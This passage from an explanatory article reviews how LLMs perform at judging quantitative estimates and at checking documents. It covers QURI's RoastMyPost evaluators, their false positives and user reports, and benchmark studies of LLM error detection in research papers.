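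In December 2025 Gooen proposed a broader method, which he called "opinion fuzzing". Fuzzing means testing software by feeding it many varied inputs. He suggested putting a question to several LLMs in 4 to 20 wordings and asking them to answer as different people, such as an expert or a skeptic. The user would then study the pattern of answers as well as the average. In his example, 20 wordings, five LLMs and four personas make 400 queries about whether US solar capacity will pass 500 gigawatts by 2030. He estimated that 400 short queries would cost between 11 cents and $3.80, depending on the LLM. He also suggested an adaptive version, in which an LLM spends a small part of the budget on a broad sample and the rest on investigating anything odd.

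The solar results in his proposal were invented for illustration, but he had also built a simple working tool. It asked many LLMs how much they agreed that there was at least a 10 percent chance of the United States losing its status as a democracy by 2030, according to The Economist's index, and how confident they were. Showing them a particular article changed many of their opinions, but critical comments on the article had little effect. This suggests that an LLM judge may give too much weight to whatever document it is reading and too little to objections. The result doesn't show whether the opinions became more accurate.

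Gooen pointed out that LLMs have similar training and therefore tend to make similar mistakes, so a tight cluster of answers can still be wrong. If each judge's error has a standard deviation of one point and the errors are independent, averaging five judges reduces it to 0.45. With a correlation of 0.5 between errors, five judges reduce it only to 0.77, and no number of judges can get it below 0.71. For the winning entry, one prompt asking an LLM to recompute every figure would probably have helped more than hundreds of opinions on how surprising the result was.

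### Questions with known answers

Checking estimates against known answers avoids the problem of relying on a judge. In May 2026, the forecasting group Sentinel used this method to test an unnamed leading LLM. Sentinel's *REALFP* (2026) covers 557 Fermi questions from a 2021 test set. The LLM showed its reasoning and gave one number for each question. An exact answer scored 1, and an answer lost a third of a point for every factor of ten it was away from the reference answer, so one wrong by a factor of a thousand scored 0.

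The average score was 0.606 and the median was 0.737, which means half of the answers were within a factor of about six of the correct one. In 2021 the best system had scored 0.32, and giving the same number every time scored 0.22. The LLM did about as well on questions with five or more steps as on those with one or two. It did worst on questions whose correct answer was below 1, where it averaged 0.391.

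Sentinel warned that some of the reference answers are wrong, which would make the LLM look worse than it is. But the questions have been public since 2021 and may have been in its training data. The improvement over 2021 is too large for either problem to explain easily, and it supports QURI's view that LLMs can give decent rough answers without writing a program.

A single number has no range, though, so it can't be tested for overconfidence. Sentinel (2026) also built a set of 29 questions to score whole Squiggle distributions against verified answers. One question is how much of the Grand Canyon a year's worth of the world's concrete would fill, and the verified answer is about 0.28 percent. An LLM wrote a program whose median was about 0.05 percent and whose 90 percent range reached only to about 0.09 percent, less than a third of the verified answer.

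The LLM's estimate of the canyon's volume was close, but it took annual concrete production to be 2.5 to 7 billion tonnes. The world makes about 4 billion tonnes of cement a year, and a cubic metre of concrete, which weighs 2,400 kilograms, contains only 300 to 400 kilograms of cement. Mixing up the two would account for nearly all of the error. Under the scoring rule for single numbers, the program's median would earn 0.74, the same as the typical answer in the larger test. But the correct answer was far outside the program's 90 percent range, so someone relying on that range to make a decision would have been almost certain of a wrong answer.

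Even a good score on ranges would not resolve QURI's doubt from 2024. The concrete question specifies exactly what to calculate, but someone estimating the value of a grant must also decide which effects to include, how to compare them and what would have happened without the money. Neither of Sentinel's tests covers those choices.

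## How RoastMyPost checks a document, and what its users found

RoastMyPost, which QURI released on 17 December 2025, attaches a comment to each passage of a document that seems wrong. It mostly gives LLMs narrow jobs, such as checking one fact or one sum, whereas QURI's contest asked one LLM for broad scores on a whole estimate. *Announcing RoastMyPost* (Gooen, 2025) presented the tool as an experiment in reviewing documents with LLMs, aimed mainly at posts on the EA Forum and LessWrong.

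### From a draft to a page of comments

A user pastes in text or enters the URL of a public post. The tool works best on documents of 200 to about 10,000 words that make factual claims and have simple formatting. Longer documents and those written in LaTeX (a typesetting system for mathematical papers) are slow to process and cause errors.

The user then picks evaluators, the separate checks that RoastMyPost runs. The site recommends a few, and users have added others of varying quality. Most evaluators split the post into chunks and check the chunks separately, many at a time, so a run usually takes one to five minutes. The comments appear beside the text, and the user can show or hide them by evaluator.

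At launch, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did almost all of the LLM work apart from web searches, which went to Perplexity. These are the main evaluators:

| Evaluator | Method | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Fact Check | Looks up a claim with Perplexity, then judges it | Little context; checks a limited number of claims per post |
| Fallacy Check | Looks for errors from a list of types, then filters its own comments | Too critical; no web search; expensive |
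| Forecast Check | Turns a prediction into a precise question, gets an LLM forecast and flags a large difference | Only yes-or-no events with a stated percentage |
| Math Check | Tries the sum in Math.js, a calculation library, and otherwise asks an LLM | Mostly simple arithmetic |
| Link Check | Asks each website whether the page exists | Many sites block such requests |
| Spell Check | A script picks UK or US spelling, then an LLM looks for mistakes | Often confuses UK and US spellings |
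| EA Epistemic Auditor | One simple prompt covers the whole post and returns comments and a rating | No web search; at most five comments |

The evaluators depend on LLM judgement to very different degrees. Link Check uses no AI, but it only checks that a page exists, so a working link to an irrelevant page will pass. If a post says that 40 nets at $5 each cost $250, Math.js can calculate the correct total of $200, and that correction is not a matter of judgement. A flag from Forecast Check is much weaker evidence. It means that an LLM's forecast, based on a very simple prompt and a few search results, differs from that of the author, who may know the subject far better.

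Fallacy Check has the most elaborate workflow. It splits the post into chunks, and an LLM comments on each one, which produces a long list of possible problems. A final step takes this list and the full post, removes some of the comments and writes a summary. If the LLM flagged a claim in the introduction as unsupported but the post supports it later, this step should delete the comment.

### Fixed steps instead of agents

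QURI set the order of these steps in advance, whereas an agent is an LLM that chooses its own next step, for example by searching again when the first results are inadequate. Gooen had tested agents and found them much slower and more expensive for marginal gains, so at launch only the math workflow included one, a small agent. Cost mattered because QURI paid for RoastMyPost and offered it free, with hourly and monthly limits on each user.

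Fixed steps were also easier to test. QURI built the complicated operations as small tools with their own web pages, so a developer could test a single step without running a full review.

The drawback soon showed up on the EA Forum. Aidan Kankyoku ran an article through the tool, and Fact Check disputed a statement about the aggressive tactics of an organisation called ICAW. Gooen found that the evaluator had done only one short Perplexity search and had relied on official sources, which said that the organisation didn't use such tactics. He thought a smart agent would have searched more, though that would have cost more. An organisation's own website is a poor source on whether its tactics are aggressive, but a workflow that always searches once can't look for a better one.

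### Polishing drafts, and the uses that would have to wait

Gooen thought RoastMyPost was already decent at polishing drafts and catching basic errors. He warned that its false positive rate was significant, so people should use it to flag passages for human review and not treat its results as authoritative.

The announcement also describes more ambitious uses through imaginary people. George links to his evaluation, which might later become a public badge, so that readers will trust his writing. Sophie runs a small research organisation and uses the tool to help evaluate posts before publishing them. Gooen called both uses aspirational because they require high-confidence results.

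The difference is mostly who has to deal with an incorrect flag. An author who knows the subject can dismiss it in seconds, but George's readers can't, and Sophie might hold back a good post because of it. Even when a report has no flags, a badge could reassure readers about statements the tool never examined, because Fact Check covers a limited number of claims.

Another imaginary user, Samantha, has LLMs draft reports and then revise them automatically in response to RoastMyPost's comments. Gooen didn't single this out as aspirational, but it seems at least as risky, because a false positive could lead the LLM to replace a true sentence with a false one before anyone looks at it. It would be safer to automate only the repair of dead links and bad arithmetic, which her drafts often contain.

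The tool also offers limited privacy. Documents pass through Anthropic, Perplexity and the monitoring service Helicone. QURI's staff could also see private documents. Gooen advised people who needed strong privacy guarantees not to use the tool.

### What happened when people tried it

About ten commenters on the two forums described trying RoastMyPost. They volunteered these reports and aren't a representative sample, so the reports show how the tool can fail but not how often.

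In a LessWrong comment on QURI's *Announcing RoastMyPost*, one author reported that the tool found two real errors in their own post. The post had an extra "the", and it said that the layers of an LLM operate in parallel when the author meant the operations within a layer. An ordinary spell-checker would not have caught the second error. But Fallacy Check kept flagging the introduction for wild leaps of logic, although the justification came in the second half of the post.

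The author blamed the chunking, which is surely part of the explanation. But when a commenter suggested rechecking possible fallacies in the context of the whole post, Gooen replied that the workflow already had such a step, though it could use a lot more work. The bad comments therefore got through even though the final filter had access to the full text.

Other reports also suggest that bigger chunks wouldn't be enough. Kankyoku had described a majority view to criticise it, but the tool treated the view as his own and called it unscientific. He thought the sentences just before and after made his position clear. In February 2026 Anthony DiGiovanni reported similar trouble when he ran philosophical drafts through the EA Epistemic Auditor and another evaluator, CRIBS. They flagged "hidden assumptions" that the drafts explicitly addressed. They also objected that a claim lacked empirical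 support when the claim was that something else lacked it. The Auditor receives the entire post, so at least some of these mistakes were failures to follow an argument it had in full. DiGiovanni still found the comments somewhat useful as a guide to how readers might misunderstand him.

Fiction caused a related problem. When a LessWrong user quoted *AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future of AI, Fact Check responded as if the user believed that OpenBrain, a company in the story, was real. Gooen acknowledged that several evaluators had trouble telling genuine claims from fictional ones.

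In the same post, Fallacy Check flagged GPT-5 and Grok 4 as models that don't exist. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), a test of how well LLMs find errors in research papers, lists the knowledge cutoff of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as March 2025, and both models came out that summer. Fallacy Check couldn't look them up because it had no web search, which would have added to the cost.

Searching didn't always prevent mistakes, either. According to Kankyoku, Fact Check claimed that there are more farmed chickens than farmed shrimps. Gooen guessed that it had confused the number killed with the number alive at any one time.

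Some of the excess was deliberate. Gooen said he had focused on catching important errors and assumed that showing too many was better than showing too few. This may help explain pedantic comments, such as one that rated a summary of a paper only partially true even though the author's whole post was about that finding. He scaled back Fallacy Check after the early complaints but still considered it overzealous.

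Opinions were divided on whether the tool was worth using. One LessWrong user found it excellent for typos, which LLMs usually handle badly because they infer what the writer meant. But the user found prompting Claude directly more useful overall, because so many of the tool's other comments rested on simple misunderstandings. Gooen had told another commenter that the tool did more than a good prompt would, since it ran separate code for each check and kept a history of past runs, but he accepted that it might not be better for that person.

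Others planned to keep using RoastMyPost. One LessWrong user said it worked quite well but strongly suggested disabling Fallacy Check. On the EA Forum, Aaron Bergman disagreed with one of the fallacies it flagged but still expected to use it again. David Reinstein had found it useful for his own posts and for work at the Unjournal, which evaluates research, though the number of overlapping comments could be overwhelming. Jamie Harris thought it needed more development or better LLMs before it would be useful to him, but intended to try it on a few more drafts.

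### Why most flags can be wrong

After looking at Kankyoku's results, Gooen pointed out that Fact Check had verified most of the claims it investigated. Kankyoku replied that this didn't help much if Fact Check also marked some true claims as false and caught few real errors. He had clicked through a bunch of flags and seen almost none that called for an edit.

Both of them could be right, as an invented example shows. Suppose a post makes 50 factual claims and 5 are wrong. The tool catches 4 of the wrong ones and wrongly flags 9 of the 45 true ones:

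```
correct verdicts: 4 + 36 = 40 of 50 claims  (80 percent)
useful flags:     4 of 4 + 9 = 4 of 13      (about 31 percent)
```

The tool judges four out of five claims correctly, but more than two-thirds of its flags are mistakes. True claims greatly outnumber false ones, so even a modest error rate on true claims produces many mistaken flags.

When a writer makes fewer mistakes, a larger share of the tool's flags are false. If only one of the 50 claims is wrong and the tool's error rates stay the same, the author can expect about ten false flags and a four-in-five chance that the real mistake is flagged too. That may be one reason careful authors were so unimpressed. It is also a reason to run the tool on a rough draft, which is likely to have more mistakes to find.

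Whether 4 useful flags out of 13 is acceptable depends on what the tool is used for. An author who spent two minutes on each flag would fix four factual errors in 26 minutes, which is worthwhile before publishing something important. This supports Gooen's preference for flagging too much, at least for people editing their own work. But catching the fifth error as well would raise the useful share only to 5 of 14, while cutting the false flags from 9 to 3 would raise it to 4 of 7. An author who has dismissed ten silly comments in a row may also stop reading before they reach a useful one.

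### Would a stronger model fix it?

One LessWrong user offered to pay for the best possible results and asked how well the most powerful models would do. Gooen had tried Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on Fallacy Check. The results seemed a bit better, but it cost much more. He didn't report how many false positives it removed.

He thought a better use of the money would be an agent that reviewed a document in depth and presented a summary. He guessed that this might cost $10 to $50 per 5,000 words with a top model, or $20 to $100 for the longest posts that RoastMyPost handles well. A research organisation might pay that for a major report, but few people would for a blog post. Building the agent would also take a lot of work, partly because other software still couldn't easily call existing agents such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

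*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of what a more powerful system could do. Its checker uses GPT-5 to look for mistakes in published AI papers, then uses GPT-5 again to remove false positives. The researchers checked 316 flags from 60 papers by hand and found that 263 were real mistakes, a precision (the share of flags that are right) of 83 percent. At that precision, the invented example above would have about one false flag for every four real errors, instead of nine.

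This is encouraging because Fallacy Check has a similar design, with one step to find problems and another to filter them. But the task in the study was easier. Bianchi and colleagues told the LLMs to report only objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, contradictions and miscalculations, and to ignore questions of judgement. Fallacy Check assesses whether an argument is good enough, which often has no clear answer. The figure may also be slightly too high, because Bianchi and colleagues did the checking themselves and chose only papers in which the checker had already flagged something potentially serious.

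The checker also missed many errors. When Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 errors in five of their own papers, it found 60 percent of them. It found 67 percent of those in mathematics and formulas, but 56 percent of those in ordinary text, which makes up most of a typical blog post.

The choice of model affects how many errors a system finds. Xi and colleagues used LLMs to make 713 flawed versions of research papers, each with an inserted error that invalidated a main claim, and asked five models to list the passages most likely to contain the error. GPT-5 included the right passage in its top ten in 39 percent of cases, compared with 21.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, RoastMyPost's launch model. RoastMyPost's users could expect better results, because the inserted errors were meant to be hard to spot and a blog post is usually much simpler than a machine-learning paper. The test doesn't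 measure false positives directly, because some of the other passages a model listed may contain genuine mistakes that were already in the paper.

Google's Paper Assistant Tool comes closest to the deep review Gooen had in mind. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler et al., 2026) describes a system that divides a paper into themed segments and spends more computing power on the difficult ones. Each reviewing agent focuses on one segment but can see the whole paper, which addresses the chunking problem. A final agent combines the reports and uses Google Search to catch invented papers or theorems. In a test on 29 known errors in mathematics and computer science papers, a single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55 percent and the full system found 90 percent.

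Jayaram and colleagues also explain why running a model repeatedly and pooling the results isn't enough. If each run raises ten possible issues and has a 10 percent chance of finding a critical one, ten runs leave a person with about 100 issues to check for one important error. Their final agent is supposed to prevent this by removing duplicates and checking the issues against search results.

The false positives didn't go away, though. Google offered an earlier version of the system to authors at two computer science conferences and received 857 survey responses. Only 56 percent of respondents at one conference and 65 percent at the other said the feedback was mostly or entirely grounded in fact. Outdated knowledge and false claims that a proof was wrong were among the most common complaints. Jayaram and colleagues report that they have since dealt with the outdated knowledge through better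 search but are still working on the faulty reasoning.

Even so, more than 90 percent of respondents at both conferences found the feedback very or mostly helpful. Like someone polishing a draft with RoastMyPost, they knew their own work and could discard bad comments. The survey therefore supports using such tools for private checks much more than for public badges.

None of these studies compares false positive rates between weaker and stronger models on the same documents, so Gooen's brief trial of Opus 4.5 is the most direct evidence about RoastMyPost. Together, they suggest that a better model would help, but that narrowing the list of errors and giving each check the full text and a proper search would help at least as much.

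Gooen had planned to do some of this work. In December 2025 he intended to keep the tool on the latest version of Sonnet and to spend perhaps a third of the year on it. He was also considering competitions in which people would build their own reviewers and compare them with a few researchers. But in June 2026 *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* ruled out major changes, so the final filter in Fallacy Check, which had let many bad comments through, is unlikely to improve much unless a volunteer works on it.
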